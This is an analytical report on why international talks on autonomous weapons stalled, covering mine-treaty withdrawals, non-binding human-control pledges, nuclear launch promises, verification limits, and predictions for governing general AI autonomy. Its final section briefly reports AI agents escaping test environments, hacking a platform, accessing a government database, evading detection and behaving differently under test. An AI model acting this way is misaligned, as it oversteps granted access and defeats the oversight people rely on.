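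The five countries had joined between 2003 and about 2012, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), so they had kept the rule for 13 to 22 years. They gave it up after Russia, which had never accepted it, invaded a neighbour. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so a threat does not always have this effect. The treaty lost 3% of its 166 members, but these were among the members most likely to need mines. The remaining members expressed "regret" in December 2025. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, found that too weak.

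The treaty's exit clause may have encouraged the five to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not while the country is at war, so a government that waits until it is invaded cannot leave until the war ends. Ukraine, already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty allows no suspension. The CCW's exit clause, which requires a year's notice, would presumably apply to a protocol on autonomous weapons, so a country that feared war would have to leave well before the war started.

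The United States also reversed its restraint on mines. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the previous administration's limits, so that US forces could use mines anywhere. A state that follows a treaty without joining it can stop without giving notice.

Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to a Landmine Monitor count that Global Rift cites. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of that total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five withdrawals cannot explain the figure, because the first took effect only in the last week of the year. Their effects will take time to appear, because a country that has destroyed its stocks needs factories or suppliers before it can lay a minefield. Lithuania planned to begin talks on buying or producing mines only after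 its exit, according to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Other countries would get less warning if an army abandoned a rule that a person must approve each attack, because it could keep the same drones and change the software.

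## Non-binding pledges on human control

Some of the governments that resisted a treaty in Geneva have promised human control in documents with no legal force. Such promises are easy to make, and their value depends on whether they set a minimum for what a person must do, whether anyone can check compliance, and whether the next government keeps them.

### The American declaration of 2023

The broadest of these promises is the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The department launched it in The Hague on 16 February 2023 and issued the final version, with ten measures, that November. It covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons. Governments that endorse it should, among other things, review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems thoroughly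 and train people to understand the systems' limits. They should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Vergun reports in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by late November 2023. They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Israel. China, Russia and India did not endorse it.

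The final version, from November, was weaker on human control than the February one. The February version said personnel should exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The November version still called for appropriate care but dropped the reference to human judgment. It also changed the ability to switch off a misbehaving system from a design requirement to one example of a safeguard. Both versions refer to "a responsible human chain of command and control", according to copies from beSpacific (2023) and Japan's Foreign Ministry. As in the GGE's guiding principles, that phrase describes military hierarchy.

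The February version also had a clause calling on states to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The November version omitted it. Most endorsers have no nuclear weapons, so removing the clause probably took nothing from them and made the declaration easier to sign. But it was the only clause that called for human control over a particular decision.

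Under the remaining measures, a commander could still send a loitering munition over 2,500 square kilometres for six hours, provided that the crew had training and the developers had tested the seeker. Nobody inspects compliance. Endorsing states hold expert meetings, share practices and help each other build expertise, according to UN Web TV.

It is unclear whether the Trump administration still treats the declaration as policy. In its *Explanation of vote* to the General Assembly's First Committee in late 2025, the American delegation called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI. It cited the Pentagon's early policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles, but not the declaration the State Department had promoted two years earlier.

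### The summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The February 2023 launch took place at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a document that governments could endorse.

| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
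| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 by July | No | No |

The totals for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Counts vary because governments can sign later. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed on the day. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45.

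The A Coruña document contains 20 principles. Signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. They also agreed to share information on national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", so each government decides what to share. Türkiye signed, and seven months later it insisted in Geneva that the GGE's text set no new standard for human control. These positions are compatible because responsibility for a weapon requires less than control over it.

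The fall in signatures reflects more than countries' views on military AI. Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be a fourth summit.

The American refusal is harder to explain away. In late 2025 the US delegation in New York rejected any UN role in controlling AI but welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". The A Coruña meeting was outside the UN, its document was non-binding, and the United States had endorsed both earlier documents under President Biden.

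### Promises about nuclear launch

The United States, Britain and France made a more specific promise at a 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three countries on 31 October, repeats the promise almost word for word. By then, the promise had survived a change of government in the United States, where Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden, and in Britain, where Labour had replaced the Conservatives.

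In its defence legislation for 2025, the US Congress also made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

China made its first statement of this kind on 16 November 2024, when Biden, with two months left in office, met President Xi Jinping in Lima. Both presidents endorsed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

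The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Western promise also covers the actions that inform that decision. The difference would matter in a false alarm. Suppose software that analyses satellite data wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a president has ten minutes to respond. If the president ordered a nuclear strike, the Biden-Xi statement would be satisfied even if nobody had examined the alert, because a human made the decision. The Western promise would also require people to take part in assessing the alert.

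The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced roughly this situation in September 1983. A satellite warning system reported five American missiles, and Petrov judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. He had no authority to launch missiles, so a promise that covered only launch decisions would not have required a human in his role.

But the Western promise is vague too. It applies to "critical" actions, a term the three governments have not defined. A government could decide that filtering radar data is routine and leave it to a machine.

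### How the nuclear powers voted

In 2025 Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to turn these promises into a common demand. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble quotes the Lima statement and the Franco-British promise.

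The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations record lists the nine states that voted against it. The table also shows that day's vote on a broader resolution about military AI.

| Resolution | Yes–no–abstaining | Voted no |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
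| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China, India and Pakistan abstained on the nuclear resolution, which demanded human control. Three other governments had promised such control in October but voted against the resolution a month later.

Their stated reason was that the text did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*. Pakistan objected that the text ignored differences in how countries run their nuclear forces and disclose information about them. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

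The complaint about benefits had some support even among states that voted yes. Switzerland thought the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. But the preamble does mention that AI might help verify disarmament, and Egypt regretted that Mexico had already given up much of the original ambition in an effort to win over the nuclear powers.

The resolution also goes further than the three Western governments' promise, which covered actions critical to a decision. The Assembly demanded control and oversight of whole systems, including warning sensors and communication links. RSIS offers another explanation, that the nuclear powers feared even a non-binding text could create expectations about their conduct. The French statement fits this explanation, because in it the three countries also denied that the treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes in any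 way to customary law.

The broader resolution on military AI called for little beyond three days of informal talks in Geneva. The First Committee had approved a similar text in 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States switched its vote from yes to no on the newer resolution, as it did on autonomous weapons.

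It also stayed away from the June 2026 talks, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Delegates discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none, and Russia firmly opposed any binding measure.

Mexico continued its campaign in November 2026, when its foreign secretary, Roberto Velasco, described an initiative to keep AI from making decisions on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026). In December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of those weapons (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026) at the end of a conference in New York that the nuclear powers did not attend.

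### Why the promise was easier for nuclear weapons

Leaders rarely face the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and they already reserve it for themselves. A president who let a machine decide would give up personal power and gain little, particularly if submarines could retaliate after a first strike. The Western governments called their promise long-standing policy, so it required no change in what their forces did.

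Human control is also easier to keep over nuclear weapons because there is more time to decide. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour, which is short for a decision about nuclear war but far longer than the few seconds a Phalanx crew may have. In a conventional war, armed forces may attack thousands of targets, and jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Requiring a person to approve each attack would then mean losing some missions and needing more staff.

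These reasons are weaker for a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system in the 1980s so that its forces could retaliate even then. By most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to act, but the system shows that a government can want some automation in nuclear command.

### What the promises are worth

| Promise | Threshold for human control | Outside check | After a change of government |
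|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | None | None | Unclear in the United States |
| REAIM documents | None | None; voluntary sharing | The United States stopped endorsing them |
| Western nuclear promise | Humans take part in "critical" actions | None | Survived in the United States and Britain |
| Biden and Xi's statement | Humans decide on nuclear use | None | Xi still in office; no clear test |

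The nuclear promises have clearer thresholds than the others, and the Western one has lasted better. But outsiders cannot confirm that any government keeps them, because nuclear command systems are among a state's most secret. RSIS points out that governments have not settled what counts as human control or oversight, or how to hold anyone accountable without transparency. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on the Assembly's approach.

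Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, described a more gradual problem in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). AI is entering early warning, intelligence and reconnaissance one task at a time, and he found it "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". A government could keep its promise that a human makes the final decision at every step, while that person relied more and more on information no human had checked.

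## Testing the explanations for the resistance

An explanation of why the talks stalled has to cover both why some governments refuse binding rules and why their refusal stopped everyone else. A theory may get only one of these right. Each theory also implies that governments would have behaved in certain ways between 2014 and 2026, so we can test it against what they did.

### The consensus rule

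The consensus rule did not create the opposition of Russia, Israel and the United States. All three also voted against a mild resolution in the General Assembly in 2025, where they had no veto.

The consensus rule does explain how roughly a dozen declared opponents could defeat 98 supporters in November 2026. Andreas Ziegler, a law professor at Lausanne, titled his post on the result *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Minimal consensus is to be expected when a text has to satisfy the most reluctant government. A majority vote would probably have opened negotiations, but it would not have made the United States or Russia join the resulting protocol.

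The rule also doesn't explain why the treaty's supporters stayed in the CCW for so long. World Politics Review attributed part of the delay to the pandemic, which could explain 2020 and 2021 but not the years since. Rosert and Sauer thought in 2020 that the supporters were too few to leave. They cited research suggesting that a new norm spreads quickly once about a third of all states, including influential ones, back it. The 98 supporting states are half of the UN's membership, yet the main opponents still have not moved. If the research is right, the treaty probably has enough supporters but too few influential ones.

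### The missing definition

For two or three years delegates struggled to define an autonomous weapon, and some argued that nobody could regulate a weapon without defining it. If they were right, the agreement on paragraph 25 in September 2026 should have made a treaty easier to reach. Two months later the Review Conference still declined to open negotiations. As far as anyone has reported, delegates argued on the last night about words such as "negotiate" and "protocol", and nobody blocked the mandate because of a dispute about which weapons it would cover.

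Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, had expected a definition of autonomous weapons to matter little. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), he argued that some governments complained about the missing definition to justify delay. He thought the search for one was misguided, and that states should instead decide which steps in selecting and attacking a target a person must perform. Much of the later drafting did concern human control, but the opponents of a treaty still did not accept one.

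So far, the lack of a definition has done more to slow the drafting than to block a treaty. But two months is a short test, and paragraph 25 is only a working description. The dispute could return if a text became binding, because the definition would then determine which weapons a government had to change.

Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign against autonomous weapons copied the one against landmines too closely. They wanted it to appeal to human dignity and to demand human control instead of a ban. We can also test this criticism against the record, because campaigners and many governments have since moved towards human control, and support for binding rules has grown.

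Better arguments may have helped win supporters, but there is little sign that they moved the main opponents. Sauer cites 2018 polls, conducted for the campaign, in which 52% of Americans, 59% of Chinese and 60% of Russians opposed autonomous weapons. The campaign had an interest in the results, but even if the polls are accurate, public opinion did not persuade any of the three governments to support the treaty that campaigners wanted.

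### The belief that existing law is enough

A government that thinks international humanitarian law (IHL) already suffices should have little reason to oppose a treaty that restates it. The Review Conference came close to testing this when one draft of the mandate proposed a protocol that would mainly codify existing law, but the opponents still did not accept a protocol.

This does not prove they were insincere. The draft left some room for new rules, and courts or allies might read a restated duty more broadly than the original. A protocol with no new rules would be a better test of their sincerity.

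The belief explains much of the drafting. The United States accepted "must" only for obligations that already existed, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created none. The belief explains Russia's position less well. A government worried only about new obligations would have had no reason to object to calling weapons "prohibited in all circumstances" when IHL already forbids their use, but Russia objected even to that, on grounds of style.

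### What an inspector could check

Suppose a treaty required a person to approve each attack, and an inspector visited a depot with 1,000 loitering munitions. The inspector could count them, examine their warheads and sensors, and check whether each had a radio that would let an operator approve targets. The inspector could also estimate from the size of the fuel tank how long a munition could fly, and so partly check a limit on duration.

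The inspector could not see whether the software waits for approval, which may depend on a single setting.

A test flight against a dummy radar would show how one munition behaved with the software installed that day. Reading the code would reveal more, but the owner would resist, since an enemy who knew the code could learn to deceive the weapon. The inspector would also have to confirm that every other munition ran the same code and that the code did not change afterwards. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that armies wrote their rules for equipment that stays much the same while in service, whereas a software update can, within a week, greatly expand what a weapon does.

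Suppose 50 of the 1,000 munitions break the rule, and the inspector examines 50 at random. If an examination always reveals a violation, the chance of catching at least one is about 93%. If it reveals a violation only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 22%.

Investigating after an attack is no easier. An autonomous strike and a remotely controlled one can leave the same wreckage. A weapon without a data link may also leave no operator's log or video. According to Small Wars Journal, this would make violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

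Nuclear inspectors have been able to tell weapons apart by their physical differences, but a software setting gives off no comparable signal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked alike from the outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring radiation because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

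Even nuclear inspectors had trouble checking software. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that ran from 2011 to 2026, they had to send their own equipment to the host country 30 days ahead, and the host could spend eight hours examining it and taking it partly apart. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that the inspectors then mainly checked whether the neutron detector still reacted to a known source. They did little or nothing to find out whether anyone had altered the detector's software, which is far simpler than a weapon's targeting software.

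Scharre and Lamberth, in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), suggested limiting physical features or visible behaviour instead. Inspectors could check a cap on warhead size, for example, but the cap would not ensure that anyone approved the target. Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), is more hopeful about rules on developing AI, because development can require thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for. A drone needs only one small computer, so inspectors would have less to find.

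Governments have accepted rules they could not verify, so the difficulty of verification alone may not explain the refusal. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, has no formal verification. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret weapons programme in violation of it. The United States and Russia also accepted the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspections.

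The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, and cancelled its laser rifle while delegates were still negotiating the ban. Governments seem willing to accept an unverifiable ban on a weapon they hardly want, but verification matters more when the weapon is valuable. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), states usually enforce arms control by reciprocity, so if one state breaks a rule, the others may build the weapon too. That threat doesn't deter a state that can hide its violation.

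### Military advantage and fear of rivals

If military value were the main cause, the armies with the most to gain would resist most, and they would object mainly to rules that limit how they fight. They would also accept rules on weapons they do not need.

Much of the record fits this explanation. Russia, Israel and the United States have invested heavily in autonomous weapons or in military AI, and in 2026 the Pentagon announced a command for autonomous warfare. China had offered to ban a weapon that hardly anyone would build, but it opposed limits on how long and over what area autonomous weapons could operate. The nuclear powers that promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches gave up little by doing so.

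Sauer lists what armies expect to gain from autonomous weapons. One person could operate dozens or hundreds of them, and they would keep working when an enemy jams their radio links. They would also react faster because no signal has to travel to an operator and back. Sauer considers this speed the main motive. Armies could at least partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons, but he sees no such substitute for autonomy.

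The wish to protect weapons programmes does not explain every state's position. France, Germany and Italy also build advanced weapons, yet they asked for a negotiating mandate. Burundi, which has no known programme to protect, voted no in the General Assembly in 2025. Alliances and unrelated diplomatic interests evidently matter too.

Expected advantage and fear of rivals are also different motives. A government that only feared its rivals would prefer that everybody give up the weapon and would ask for a treaty with wide membership and strict checks, while one that expected to come out ahead would refuse even such a treaty. The American argument that a fixed standard would handicap US forces against adversaries who ignore it suggests fear. But neither the United States nor Russia seems to have offered to accept limits if the other did, which fits expected advantage better. This evidence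 is not decisive, because a fearful government might also see no point in proposing a treaty that nobody could verify.

India may be a clearer case. Sauer thought India also saw a chance to catch up with the most advanced armies, whatever reasons it gave in Geneva.

States can accept binding rules on a weapon despite its military value. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argued in 2019 that norms and organised groups of experts can slow the spread of even those weapons that states want, as they did with nuclear arms. AI researchers tried something similar with open letters in 2015 and 2017, but the letters have so far had little visible effect on the governments that resist.

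### Autonomous weapons in use

Public evidence that autonomous weapons have killed people is recent and limited. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, and that such drones could attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that any drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone.

A more specific claim became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test in about mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line, switched to what he called "Terminator mode", then cut their communications and attacked whatever their software identified as a target in a set area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time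 for new rules* (2026).

The evidence that the quadcopters killed anyone is indirect. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reported that piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Something else may have killed them, since soldiers on that front died in many ways. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and a Ukrainian commander said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems. Nobody has published how often the quadcopters picked the right target.

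The other main case is a Russian drone attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) relayed a New York Times report about it. Experts believed the three victims were the first people a Russian weapon had killed without a human in the loop. The drone used a small Nvidia computer that is not on sale in Russia but is available from resellers. Outsiders cannot easily confirm how the drone chose its target, for the same reasons an inspector could not.

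Weapons that need less from a pilot have become more common. In October 2026 a Ukrainian soldier told Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, that AI could spot a target a kilometre away, before the pilot did, and guide the drone towards it.

### Did use in war change positions?

Russia doubted the point of the talks in 2014 and resisted a treaty in 2018 and 2021, before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. This is evidence against the explanation that the fighting hardened positions, though the war probably did worsen Russia's procedural disputes with the EU.

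Use in war did not create most of the support for rules either. According to campaigners, a majority of the parties already wanted a treaty in 2021. The number of states calling the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations rose between September 2025 and August 2026. A simpler explanation for this rise is that the draft was nearing completion, although the reports from Ukraine also appeared during those months. The reports mainly gave existing supporters, such as Panama, another argument.

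Countries that fear Russia have taken different positions. Finland and Poland both left the mine treaty in early 2026. Finland supports negotiations on autonomous weapons, but Poland did not vote for the 2025 resolution. Ukraine has backed resolutions on the role of humans in the use of force, and officially says that it fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

Use may matter more for what people come to regard as normal. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) studied how military practice can change norms. In their later book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms*, they argue that decades of automated air defence have set a standard for what counts as meaningful human control. The 2026 drafting partly supports this. Singapore rejected a demand for continuing human influence because air defence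 could not meet it, and the adopted text would let armies keep most of their existing weapons.

But practice alone does not decide whether a government wants a treaty. Germany operates Patriot air-defence batteries and still asked for a negotiating mandate.

Practice can also weaken an existing rule. Bode and Huelss (2017) cite submarine warfare in the Second World War. Governments had agreed in the 1930s that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first bringing the crew to safety, but the main naval powers on both sides broke the rule. The judges at Nuremberg found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated it, but did not base his sentence on this, partly because the American navy had done the same in the Pacific.

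### New governments and the arms industry

The American position on a treaty stayed the same under Trump and Biden, which suggests that changes of government were not the main cause of the resistance. Trump's return explains only the shift on General Assembly resolutions and the REAIM documents, neither of which would have constrained the armed forces much.

Companies could also have influenced their governments. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) warns that firms with technical knowledge may gain undue influence over international rules, even if states formally make every decision. This warning is weak evidence that companies caused the refusal in Geneva. Israel's exports of the Harpy would fit the theory, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic goes against it, because the government resisted restrictions that its supplier wanted.

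### How much each explanation accounts for

The table asks which explanations account for six events. The judgements are rough, and a different choice of events would change the totals.

| Event | Military advantage | Existing law | Definition | Verification | Consensus rule | War or new government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties decline a treaty mandate, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
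| China offers a very narrow ban, 2018 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Nuclear powers promise human control of launches, 2022 and 2024 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| United States turns against resolutions and pledges, 2025 and 2026 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Delegates weaken the limits on use, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Opponents reject even a protocol that mainly codifies law, 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

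Military advantage ranks first because it explains both what the resisting governments refused and what they would accept. It is also the hardest explanation to refute, since governments rarely admit to it and outsiders have to infer it from their behaviour. The consensus rule ranks second because it explains how the opponents blocked binding rules but not why they objected to them.

The belief that existing law suffices ranks third and best explains the draft's choice of verbs. Wartime use and changes of government rank fourth because they mainly explain when governments changed their tone. The difficulty of verification ranks fifth. It gives governments that value these weapons another reason to distrust a treaty, but governments have accepted other bans they could not check. The problem of definition ranks last because the September 2026 agreement removed much of that obstacle and the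 refusal continued.

If this order is right, a better definition or a new inspection method would probably not be enough to persuade the United States or Russia to accept binding rules. They would have to decide that autonomous weapons are worth less to them, as the Pentagon did with blinding lasers in 1995.

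## What the talks predict for rules on general AI autonomy

If governments resisted rules on autonomous weapons mainly because they expected a military advantage, some may resist rules on general AI autonomy for the same reason. General AI autonomy is the freedom of general-purpose AI systems to act without human approval, whether in writing software, moving money or planning an attack.

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

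### Who reasons from weapons to general AI

Few authors argue directly from the Geneva talks to general AI. Many start from nuclear arms control instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this literature and reports, among other lessons, that governments can rely on norms, transparency and communities of experts where they cannot formally verify compliance with a rule.

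Matthijs Maas comes closer in a 2025 book that covers civilian, military and advanced AI together. According to a review by the law professor Simon Chesterman, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), Maas doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques, because the techniques also have civilian uses or do not match any particular harm. Maas would regulate capabilities instead, and sees growing support for a red line around AI in nuclear command.

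Chesterman objects that Maas keeps writing about what "we" should do, without explaining why the governments and companies with the power to do it would want to. The same objection applies to the Geneva talks, where 98 states wanted a binding instrument and the main military powers did not.

Others have also used civilian law to think about weapons. At a side event that UNODA lists for 1 September 2026, speakers compared the EU's and South Korea's AI laws to see what the GGE could learn about human control. The event's title mentioned a "retreat from 'meaningful'".

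The five predictions in this section are extrapolations from the Geneva record, and none of these authors should get the blame for them.

### What the two subjects have in common

In both autonomous weapons and general AI, a few countries have most of the capability, and many others want rules. The leading AI companies are mostly American or Chinese.

Autonomy is also hard to inspect in both weapons and general AI. One software setting can determine whether a munition waits for approval, and the same is true of whether an AI agent asks before it makes a payment. An agent may be even harder to check because it may behave differently during a test. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, told the Security Council that some systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

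There is also no agreed measure of control. At the same meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for advanced AI to remain under meaningful human control, according to Xinhua's paraphrase. Campaigners had introduced that phrase for weapons 13 years earlier, and governments still have not defined it.

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software takes 2,000 actions in an hour. A person who spends 30 seconds on each can check 120 of them, so the company would need 17 people to supervise one agent. It could instead limit in advance which accounts the agent can use and how much it can spend, or trust the developer's testing. Delegates in Geneva had roughly the same three options. But under the law of war, the unit a person must judge is the attack. For an agent's work, nobody has settled whether a person should approve each command, each purchase or a whole month-long project.

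Several governments also take similar positions in both fields:

| State | Autonomous weapons | General AI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes binding rules | Rejects global governance of AI |
| Russia | Each state should define human control | Each state should define human control |
| China | Offered a ban on a very narrow class | Does not oppose oversight within the UN |
| Türkiye | Accepts no new obligations | Signed a call for AI to stay under human control |
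| Britain | Has not committed to a treaty | Wants a single set of global standards |

Russia's deputy ambassador told the Security Council that each state should decide for itself how people control AI, and that any dialogue must be based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. Russia had said much the same about weapons a few weeks earlier. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

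China differs from the United States more on general AI than on weapons. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That openness has not yet been tested in negotiations over a draft text.

### Where the two subjects differ

Private companies build the most advanced AI, and a small number of them decide what to build, how fast and with which safeguards. This could make rules easier to write, because a government can regulate a company by ordinary law, without a treaty. Some companies also ask for rules. Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both urged the Security Council to set safeguards. But Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

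Much civilian law also already applies to AI. Courts can use product liability and human rights law against unsafe or biased systems, and courts have more power over a company than anyone has over an army. Chesterman thinks the main gap is that there are no red lines for AI that people could neither control nor contain.

Inspectors could check compliance with some AI rules by looking for the computing hardware involved. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 800 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would take 29 days, but they would fill a data centre that uses as much electricity as a small town, and inspectors could find a site that large.

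But this would only check who trains large models, not whether a person approves what a finished model does. Running a model takes much less hardware than training it, and anyone can copy a model whose developer publishes the weights. For autonomous weapons, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* could suggest little more than looking for a bottleneck in manufacturing.

The last difference is who gets hurt. A loitering munition that picks the wrong target usually harms people on or near the enemy's side, whereas an AI system that escapes control starts inside its developer's network. A government therefore has a selfish reason to control its own AI even if its rivals do not control theirs. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern only partly, because OpenAI's agents harmed another company, and Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database.

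The selfish reason also persuades only governments that believe in the danger. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping has said that AI must develop under human control.

### Five predictions

| Prediction | Basis in the weapons record | It fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree on the words "human control" without a threshold | The September text calls control necessary but sets no minimum | The leading powers agree which actions a person must approve |
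| Rules exempt the military and national security | Military powers refused new limits on their forces | A binding text covers a leading power's military AI |
| Pledges come before treaties | Governments that resisted a treaty signed political declarations | Treaty talks on frontier AI open by November 2027 |
| Coalitions form without the leading powers | The mine and cluster munition treaties | The United States and China both join a broad agreement with outside checks |
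| The first binding rules between leading powers cover uses they do not want | Blinding lasers | They accept a limit that slows their own most advanced work |

"Frontier AI" here means the most advanced general-purpose models. The European texts date from 2024, so they can show whether the pattern holds outside Geneva but not whether anyone could have forecast it.

### The European texts

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about human control than anything the GGE has agreed. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, which resembles the "context-appropriate" control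 discussed in Geneva.

The Act sets a real threshold for one use, identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

The prediction about empty wording therefore fails inside the EU, where governments and parliament can pass such a law by majority. But Article 14 applies to a general AI agent only when someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. The Act instead requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice lists loss of control as one of these. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December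 2027.

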